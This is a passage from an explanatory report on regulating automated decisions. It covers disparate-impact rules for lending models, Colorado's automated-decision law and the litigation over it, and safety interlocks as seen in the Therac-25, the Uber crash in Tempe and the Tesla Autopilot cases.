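Model B approves 70 more people from the second group and 20 fewer from the first. It can be more or less profitable than model A, depending on how much the lender earns on repaid loans and loses on defaults. If each repaid loan earns $500 and each default loses $5,000, A makes $229,500 and B makes $232,500, so the lender has no business reason to prefer A. If each default loses $8,000, A makes $76,500 and B makes only $67,500. Under the effects test, the lender could then argue that B does not meet its business need as well, and the other side could answer that the difference is small.

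Pairs like this are fairly common, because many combinations of inputs carry much the same information. To find them, a developer can drop one input at a time, retrain the model, and compare both the accuracy and the ratio. A more powerful method builds the disparity into training, so that the computer minimizes:

**prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates**

When λ is zero, the model is trained only for accuracy. Raising λ narrows the gap, but accuracy usually falls further as the gap shrinks. The developer then picks a value for λ, which requires somebody to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up.

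Lenders must also know which group each applicant belongs to. Mortgage lenders collect this information, but Regulation B generally stops other lenders from asking about race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. For example, in a country with only Black and White residents, half the people with a certain surname might be Black. If an applicant with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 0.02 percent of the country's Black residents and 0.01 percent of its White residents, the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 0.02) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01), or two-thirds. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals but can be good enough for comparing thousands of applications.

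After the dispute over college graduates, Upstart tried this search under outside supervision by letting the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm identified alternatives that it thought would reduce disparities for Black applicants, but the two sides could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to sacrifice, which Regulation B never specified. The firm's final report in 2024 recorded an impasse.

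Federal examiners were pushing lenders in the same direction. In January 2025 the CFPB described examinations of credit card lenders, some of whose models used more than 1,000 inputs. Its examiners found disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants, and used freely available software to find alternative models that seemed to predict about as well. They told the lenders to test for disparate impact and look for alternatives themselves. Supporters of use-based regulation hope it will work much like this, with officials who understand the industry examining particular products before anyone sues, but the practice lasted only as long as the officials wanted it to.

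### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, on the grounds that this liability forces businesses to consider race and balance their results by race to avoid it. The order also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, stopped bringing these claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

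The CFPB went further and changed the regulation, with a proposal in November 2025 and a final rule published on April 22, 2026. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the official page for Regulation B, summarizes three amendments. The agency deleted the effects test and added a statement that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. It narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of an intent to discriminate. It also barred companies from using race, color, national origin or sex to define eligibility for special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach groups they have underserved.

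The narrower ban on discouragement also matters for automated marketing. Rouzer points out that regulators had used the old wording against lenders that avoided advertising or opening branches in Black neighborhoods. An advertising algorithm can produce the same pattern without anyone making a statement. People who never see the offer do not apply, so comparisons of approval rates leave them out.

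The CFPB's legal argument is based on the wording of ECOA. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB noted that the Supreme Court has not held that every discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims. Where the Court has allowed them, as in housing and employment, it relied on phrases about a practice's effects, such as making a home "otherwise" unavailable. ECOA forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" and has no such phrase.

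Opponents answer that Congress intended the effects test, and that courts and regulators of both parties accepted it for decades. Congressional reports from 1976 support them, since they refer to employment cases about discriminatory effects. But the current Supreme Court gives much more weight to a statute's text than to committee reports. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, expects the question to reach the Court and thinks its conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. That seems likely, though judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so the CFPB's opinion does not settle the question by itself.

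The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and made only clarifying edits to the rule, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026). By the CFPB's own account, most comments opposed the rule, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, had four language models sort the comments and reported in *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB and Acting Director Vought* (2026) that 96 percent of the unique ones opposed removing disparate impact. The group is suing over the rule, so it has an interest in a high number, but the CFPB also described most comments as opposed. An agency must answer commenters' serious objections even though it doesn't have to do what most of them want, and the lawsuit alleges that the CFPB failed to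 follow proper procedure.

The alliance sued in Washington on May 27, 2026, together with the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the companies sell lenders statistical analysis, software and other help with fair-lending compliance. They stand to lose business if lenders stop testing. The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while she considers the case, and it remains in force for now. Both sides want her to decide without a trial, and their written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts, on October 29.

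### What survives

Intentional discrimination is still illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that chose an input because it stood in for race would be breaking the law, but someone would have to prove that intent. A developer who keeps whatever inputs improve accuracy usually has no such intent. A lender can also choose not to compare results across groups, which leaves less evidence to find.

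Lenders still have some reason to test for disparate impact. Borrowers generally have five years to sue under ECOA, and in that time a court or a new administration could restore the old standard. But the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, which considerably weakens the incentive to test.

Mortgage borrowers have stronger protection because the Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the act allows disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot repeal the Court's decision, and borrowers can bring these cases themselves. The act does not cover credit cards, car loans or ordinary student loans.

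The duty to give reasons also remains, because Congress wrote it into ECOA itself and the CFPB's 2026 amendments did not change it. A borrower refused by a lender that uses a neural network can still demand specific reasons. Those reasons will be less useful in court than before, because evidence that a factor disadvantages one group more than others no longer establishes a violation of Regulation B.

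For loans other than mortgages, that leaves disparate impact enforcement mainly to the states. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Campbell's office alleged that Earnest's refinancing model had used the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. Every applicant from the same college got the same figure, however reliable their own record. The office said this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms.

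Earnest also allegedly trained its models on underwriters' discretionary decisions and did not test the models for disparate impact. Another automatic rule allegedly rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, and Earnest allegedly gave some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. Besides paying, Earnest agreed to adopt written policies, regular fair-lending tests and internal controls for its models, and to report to the attorney general on its compliance.

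Because the company settled, no judge weighed the evidence. The state still achieved things that New York's audit law and the Workday suit have not. Massachusetts could make a lender change how it manages its models, whereas New York's Local Law 144 does not let officials order an employer to fix a biased tool. The Massachusetts attorney general could also demand internal records before suing, without waiting for thousands of borrowers to realize that a formula had scored them.

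State enforcement depends on state law and on who holds office. A case that relies on ECOA alone is now much weaker, but states can use their own civil rights and consumer protection statutes. On September 17, 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A national lender may prefer one model for the whole country, which would extend the stricter states' protections to borrowers elsewhere, but it could instead run a separate model for those states.

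State rules face opposition as well. The Justice Department has challenged Colorado's law on automated decisions, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association claims that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

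This objection has some force against the search for less discriminatory models. A lender that picks model B because of its ratio has considered race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. But the Court objected to discarding results that people had already earned, and said that employers may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Choosing between two formulas before anyone applies looks more like designing the exam, particularly if the lender only drops an input and then scores everyone the same way. Training a model with a penalty for racial gaps is harder to defend, since the applicants' race directly shapes the formula. If courts treat both methods as intentional discrimination, a lender that finds model B could be safer keeping model A.

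## Colorado's law on automated decisions and how it divides fault

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, a law that would have made lenders, employers and landlords guard against discrimination by their software before anyone complained. It was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, health care, insurance and government services. In May 2026, weeks before companies were due to start complying, the legislature voted to replace it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

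### The 2024 act

The 2024 act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This resembles the negligence standard in tort law. Suppose a vendor tests a tool that ranks job applicants, finds that it marks women down for gaps in employment, and sells it unchanged. That vendor would probably have broken the law, while one that tested carefully and missed an obscure bias might not have. New York City's Local Law 144 contains no duty of reasonable care.

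Deployers also had to adopt a risk management policy and complete impact assessments. The act also required reports to the state attorney general about discrimination risks. These duties might have produced some of the evidence that the Workday plaintiffs lack, by requiring someone to look for it.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but expressed "reservations", warning that it could "tamper innovation and deter competition", according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024) gave the bill a wide scope, which included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation that a company used as a basis for one of these decisions. An employer that relied partly on a chatbot's summary of a résumé could have fallen within it. The amendment set a start date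 of February 1, 2026. Legislators later tried to revise the act but could agree only to postpone it to June 30, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

### xAI's suit and the federal intervention

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court in Colorado to block the act. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak and by favoring some viewpoints over others. This argument seems stronger when applied to an essay Grok writes than to a score that ranks job applicants. xAI also claimed that the act burdened business in other states and denied companies equal protection.

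xAI also claimed that the act was too vague to follow. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* lists "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" among the terms that xAI considered poorly defined. Since only the attorney general could enforce the act, xAI said, the vague wording would let that office enforce it arbitrarily. The complaint quoted Polis's doubts and similar ones from other Colorado Democrats, including the defendant, Attorney General Phil Weiser.

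The US Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation. Its argument, set out in a press release (Justice Department, 2026), rests on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits how states may treat people differently by race or sex. The department objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and that it exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", as quoted in xAI's complaint.

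The objection to the exemption is the stronger of the two because the exemption let a company treat people differently by race for some purposes. A company can prevent disparate impact without doing that, for example when a lender only drops an input from its formula.

The Colorado attorney general's office declined to comment on these arguments, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Weiser then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines, because the legislature might replace the act. Four days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred the state from investigating or penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*).

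### What the new law covers

Sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, the Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It can be about price as well as access, so a lender that approves a loan at a rate the borrower can't afford may owe the same explanation as a lender that refuses.

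The act excludes advertising, search and fraud prevention, so an employer does not have to comply merely because an algorithm chooses who sees its job posting. Ball and Ramakrishnan had complained that the Texas bill would require compliance in that case. But the Colorado act also excludes an algorithm that never shows a loan offer to people in Black neighborhoods.

The law also excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for the decisions it covers and their usage policy forbids that use. The maker of a chatbot such as Grok can probably avoid most of the law with a clause in its terms of use. An employer that sets up the chatbot to rank applicants anyway probably cannot rely on this exclusion, because it intends that use.

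The act has special rules for some industries. Insurers already covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Hospitals mostly owe patients only a general notice that they use advanced technology, but a hospital that uses software to hire nurses must follow the act like any other employer.

The software's output must also "materially influence" the decision, which means it must be more than a trivial factor (the act says "non-de minimis") and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options. Suppose a recruiter gives equal weight to a score, an interview and a reference. New York City's law would not apply, but Colorado's act probably would if the score affected who got the job.

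California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day but have a higher threshold for coverage. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. The regulations don't apply to a business if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

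| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits, with some exemptions | Businesses above a threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue |
| Role of the software | More than a trivial factor, and it affects the outcome | Decides without real human involvement |
| Decisions covered | Jobs, housing, lending, education, health care, insurance, government services | Jobs, housing, lending, education, health care |
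| Before the decision | Short notice, which can be a public posting | Detailed notice, including any right to opt out |
| Afterward | Explanation, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable | Access to how the system produced its output, and an appeal if the business offers no opt-out |

Colorado's law covers far more decisions than California's, but California's gives people more rights when it applies. Californians can sometimes refuse the automated process, but not for some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

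### From the vendor's documents to a human review

Under SB 26-189, a developer must give each deployer documents that describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data. It must also provide instructions for monitoring the tool and for human review, and tell deployers about significant updates. The act does not require anyone to test for bias, so a developer that never tests may have no known bias to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public whether developers should have to describe their tests or state that they ran none.

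A deployer has to tell people about the tool before using it, and a link near the application form is enough. It has to give more useful information after a bad outcome. Suppose a hospital's software ranks a nurse 300th out of 400 applicants and the hospital rejects the application. Within 30 days, the hospital must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain the nurse's rights, and offer a simple way to ask for more information. The nurse can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The hospital has to provide these details to the extent the developer supplied them, but it can withhold trade secrets if it tells the nurse it is doing so.

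Colorado's law requires less explanation than the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which a lender must give a rejected borrower specific reasons. Colorado requires only a description of the software's role. Unless the attorney general's rules require more, the hospital could say only that a ranking tool placed the nurse too low.

The nurse can also correct the data. If the software treated a current nursing license as expired, the hospital must explain how to get the record fixed. The nurse cannot demand a different score, since the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. But the nurse can ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to reverse the decision. The reviewer must consider the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. The hospital must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it might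 argue that it does not have to reconsider hundreds of rejections.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must first give a company 60 days to cure a violation if it thinks a cure is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company can cure a missing notice by sending it late, but the job may have gone to someone else by then. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of one full-time employee. That funding looks small for a law that covers landlords, banks and schools as well as employers, since New York City struggled to enforce a law that covered only hiring software.

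### What the legislature dropped

SB 26-189 removes the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). It also removes the duty to report known or foreseeable discrimination risks to the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*. The law relies instead on existing discrimination laws, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains.

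These were the parts of the 2024 act that would have made companies look for bias. Under SB 26-189, a company can meet every notice requirement while using a tool that rejects women twice as often as men, and someone else has to discover the pattern and sue. The new notices help a little, because a rejected applicant will know that software played a part and can find out who made it.

### Dividing the damages

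Section 6-1-1707 of the new law covers suits under state anti-discrimination law. Developers and deployers may both be liable under it, and courts must decide each one's share of the fault. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the plaintiffs have to persuade a court that a vendor was its customers' agent.

In a hypothetical case, a vendor trains a screening tool on skewed hiring records. An employer uses the tool, notices that it rejects nearly everyone over 50, and keeps using it. A rejected applicant sues both companies for age discrimination and wins $100,000. The court puts 60 percent of the fault on the employer and 40 percent on the vendor. The table shows the result and two variations.

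| Facts | Employer pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|
| The employer used the tool as the vendor intended | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| The same, but the contract says that the employer will cover the vendor's damages | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| The employer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended | $100,000 | $0 |

The contract makes no difference because the act voids it. A promise to cover someone else's losses is called an indemnity. Without this rule, a large vendor could put one in every contract it signs and would then have much less reason to fix its tool. The act does let companies buy insurance, so an insurer might pay the vendor's $40,000. The vendor's incentive to fix the tool would then come mainly from the price of its next policy.

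For the last row, suppose the vendor sold its software only for scheduling interviews, and the employer used the data on applicants' availability to decide whom to reject. The vendor is then not liable under this section. The $100,000 assumes that the court puts all the fault on the employer, which seems the natural reading. The act does not specify what happens if the court still finds the vendor partly at fault, and the applicant might then recover only the employer's share. The act also allows an indemnity in this situation if the vendor supplied the required documents, so the employer may have to pay the vendor's legal costs.

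Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products narrowly. But a manual that forbids screening will not help a vendor much if its sales staff pitched the tool for screening, because the act also takes into account how the developer marketed, advertised and configured the tool.

Dividing fault can leave the applicant with less than the full damages. If the vendor in the first row goes bankrupt, the applicant may collect only the employer's $60,000. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. SB 26-189 does not create that right, but it preserves it where existing law provides it. An employer that built its own software owes the full amount itself, so an applicant who sues it does not face this problem.

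### The attorney general's rules

The act requires Weiser to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on the explanations, corrections and reviews. It also lets him clarify the term "materially influence", and his office published two possible standards in August 2026. Under Standard 1, an output falls outside the law only if its effect on the decision was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output can fall outside the law if other factors played a "significantly larger role". If an interview counted for 80 percent of a hiring decision and a software score for 20 percent, Standard 1 would cover the score, but Standard 2 might not.

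Weiser's revised draft of October 6 adopted Standard 2, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). This brings Colorado closer to California, because Standard 2 also depends on whether the person deciding understood the subject, looked at other information and had the authority to choose differently. The tech industry group CCIA (2026) had complained in July that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. Standard 2 fits the statute awkwardly, since few people would call a fifth of a decision trivial. It could also let employers avoid the law by giving the score less weight, as they can in New York City.

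The draft limits this by presuming that a score or ranking influenced the decision if it was about the applicant, the recruiter saw it or software used it to filter what the recruiter saw, and the outcome matched it. The employer can then offer evidence that the score mattered little. An employer whose recruiters never open the lowest-ranked applications would find that hard to show.

The Chamber objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A careful recruiter who ignores a good tool will still agree with it most of the time, so the presumption will often apply to people who did their own work. But the employer can keep records of how its recruiters decided, and a rejected applicant has no access to them. Putting the burden on the employer seems reasonable if those records are not too expensive to keep.

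AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, raised a different concern. It pointed out that in high-volume lending the deciding factor is often a fixed rule, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and no person reviews the file. The October draft accepts a consistently applied cutoff as evidence that a model's output did not decide the outcome. This makes sense for a bankruptcy rule, but less sense for a minimum credit score, another of AFSA's examples, because a formula produces that score.

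According to the Chamber's comments, the October draft would also make deployers name the sources of their data, including specific data brokers, and give people their final score or ranking on request. The Chamber opposes both requirements and says that revealing scores could help fraudsters reverse-engineer a model. The act already excludes fraud prevention, where that risk is real. Access to the score would matter a great deal to job applicants because it would show whether software had scored them, which is disputed in the Workday case.

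The Chamber also calls the draft's requirements for human review too prescriptive because, it says, the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. The Chamber understates the statute, which also requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and not default to the software. Its complaint about timing is more persuasive. Companies will get the final rules shortly before they take effect, and the Chamber wants them to have at least 12 months after publication to comply. Weiser's office has made only a nonbinding promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Tech and banking groups made similar complaints at the public hearing on October 26, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

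Consumer advocates, by contrast, criticized the draft as too lenient. In joint comments, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step. But EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Standard 2 partly supports that criticism.

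### Whether the pause still stands

xAI's suit was still pending in early October and enforcement was still suspended, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The suspension has mattered more than it might seem. SB 26-189 repeals the 2024 act only from January 1, 2027, so the old act's start date of June 30 apparently passed with its duties still on the books.

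It is less clear that the order will protect anyone after January 1. Chung issued it in a dispute over the 2024 act, and Weiser's statement about enforcement priorities suggests he expects to enforce the new law. The Justice Department would have to rework its case, because SB 26-189 contains neither the duty to prevent disparate impact nor the diversity exemption. xAI's free speech claim could survive in a narrower form, since the new law still requires developers to write documents and deployers to send notices.

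## Safety interlocks in radiation machines, cars and trading systems

Colorado's law will let rejected applicants know that software played a part, but it does not require the software to stop when something goes wrong. Regulators of dangerous machines often require such a stop. They study how a machine hurt someone, work out what state it was in at the time, and require a mechanism that keeps it from acting in that state. This regulation by failure mode is a form of use-based regulation.

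A safety interlock blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions hold, whatever the main controller commands. In a microwave oven, for example, a switch cuts the power when someone opens the door, even if the timer is still running. An interlock must be able to sense the dangerous state and stop the action even when the controller fails.

Suppose a controller orders a dangerous action once in 10,000 uses, and the interlock misses one in 1,000 of those. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of an accident in any one use is:

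**1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000**

But if the interlock uses the same faulty reading that caused the controller's error, it fails whenever the controller does, and the risk stays at 1 in 10,000.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by the government-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

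The Therac-25 treated shallow tumors with a beam of electrons. For deeper ones, it used a beam current about 100 times greater, with a metal target to turn the electrons into X-rays and a filter that absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The main danger of such a machine is that it will fire the stronger beam with no target or filter in the way. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, but its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors.

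On March 21, 1986, a man came to a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, for 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) of electron treatment on his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e", and pressed return through the remaining fields, all within about eight seconds. The software had already begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and a bug made it miss any correction after the first moments. Another part of the program detected the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. This left the beam set for X-rays with no target in its path, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

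The operator turned the beam on, and the machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. Harmless stops were common and she could resume with a single key, so she pressed it. The patient, who felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, was getting up when the second burst hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident.

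AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the center put the machine back into service. Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could trigger the malfunction by typing fast enough.

The Therac-20 contained the same bug. A physicist in Chicago noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, and he traced the problem to the odd ways they edited the settings. The independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. This is unusually good evidence for interlocks, because the two machines shared a software error and only the one without hardware protection injured patients.

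AECL first responded to the Tyler deaths by telling hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and disable the switch beneath it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and demanded a fuller plan. While AECL was still revising it, a different bug caused an accident in Yakima, Washington. A counter that could not go above 255 rolled over to zero, which made the software skip its check of the turntable. A patient prescribed 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. Fixing the Tyler bug alone would not have protected this patient, but the independent turntable check that Canadian officials had requested from AECL 14 months earlier probably would have.

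The FDA then told AECL to advise hospitals against routine use and refused to accept a plan without a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan, in July 1987, added a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse. Other changes blocked the beam when the turntable was out of position and made operators re-enter the whole prescription after a dose fault. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic results.

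### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

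| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. The car is going 44 mph. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects an unknown object. The system predicts that it will stay still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle. |
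| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second hold on braking begins. |
| 0.2 | The hold ends. The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. The car is going 39 mph. |

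Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

Uber called the one-second hold "action suppression". It had added the hold because the system sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. After the hold, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the system gave her no warning when the hold began.

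The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup switched it off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Uber evidently decided the backup was worth having. It changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which braking commands took priority, and kept Volvo's system on when it resumed testing.

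The operator looked down toward her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She was watching a video, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cut operators per car from two to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The board does not decide legal fault. The operator was one of two backups, and Uber had switched off the other. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

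### The Tesla verdict and the rules for automated driving

A civil jury can divide responsibility more finely. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

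In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable McGee's inattention, as Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports. It put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. The plaintiffs' losses came to about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

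**(0.33 × $129 million) + $200 million ≈ $243 million**

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending that summer. Kuai Keji (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That cap would reduce the total to about $170 million if it were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of compensatory damages, but would not change the total if it were based on the full $129 million.

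In a brief summarized in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a business coalition objects to any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The objection has some merit, because a jury told Tesla six years after the crash that its safeguards were inadequate, whereas regulators can tell every carmaker beforehand what to install. But if carmakers only had to match standard practice, none would have to add a new safeguard until its competitors did.

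Safeguards that drivers can override also offer little protection against drivers' own mistakes. In a fatal Texas crash, the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Carmakers have good reason to allow overrides, since the software may be wrong.

American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and states decide who may operate automated cars on their roads. At the time of the Tempe report, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no required standard for automatic emergency braking or automated driving. In 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving these systems, and it amended the order in 2025. In 2024 it adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians in the dark, which most new cars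 must meet by September 2029. That standard covers the kind of backup Uber switched off, but not the safety of a company's self-driving software. The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing such software on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) replied by letter.

State rules on driverless cars differ widely. California requires permits for testing and for public use, and since July 2026 its police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Britain has gone further by making a company, and generally not the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how an authorized car drives itself. The government plans to fully implement the law that does this, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in 2027. The act might not have protected Vasquez, whose job was to supervise a system still in testing.

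### Knight Capital and the market access rule

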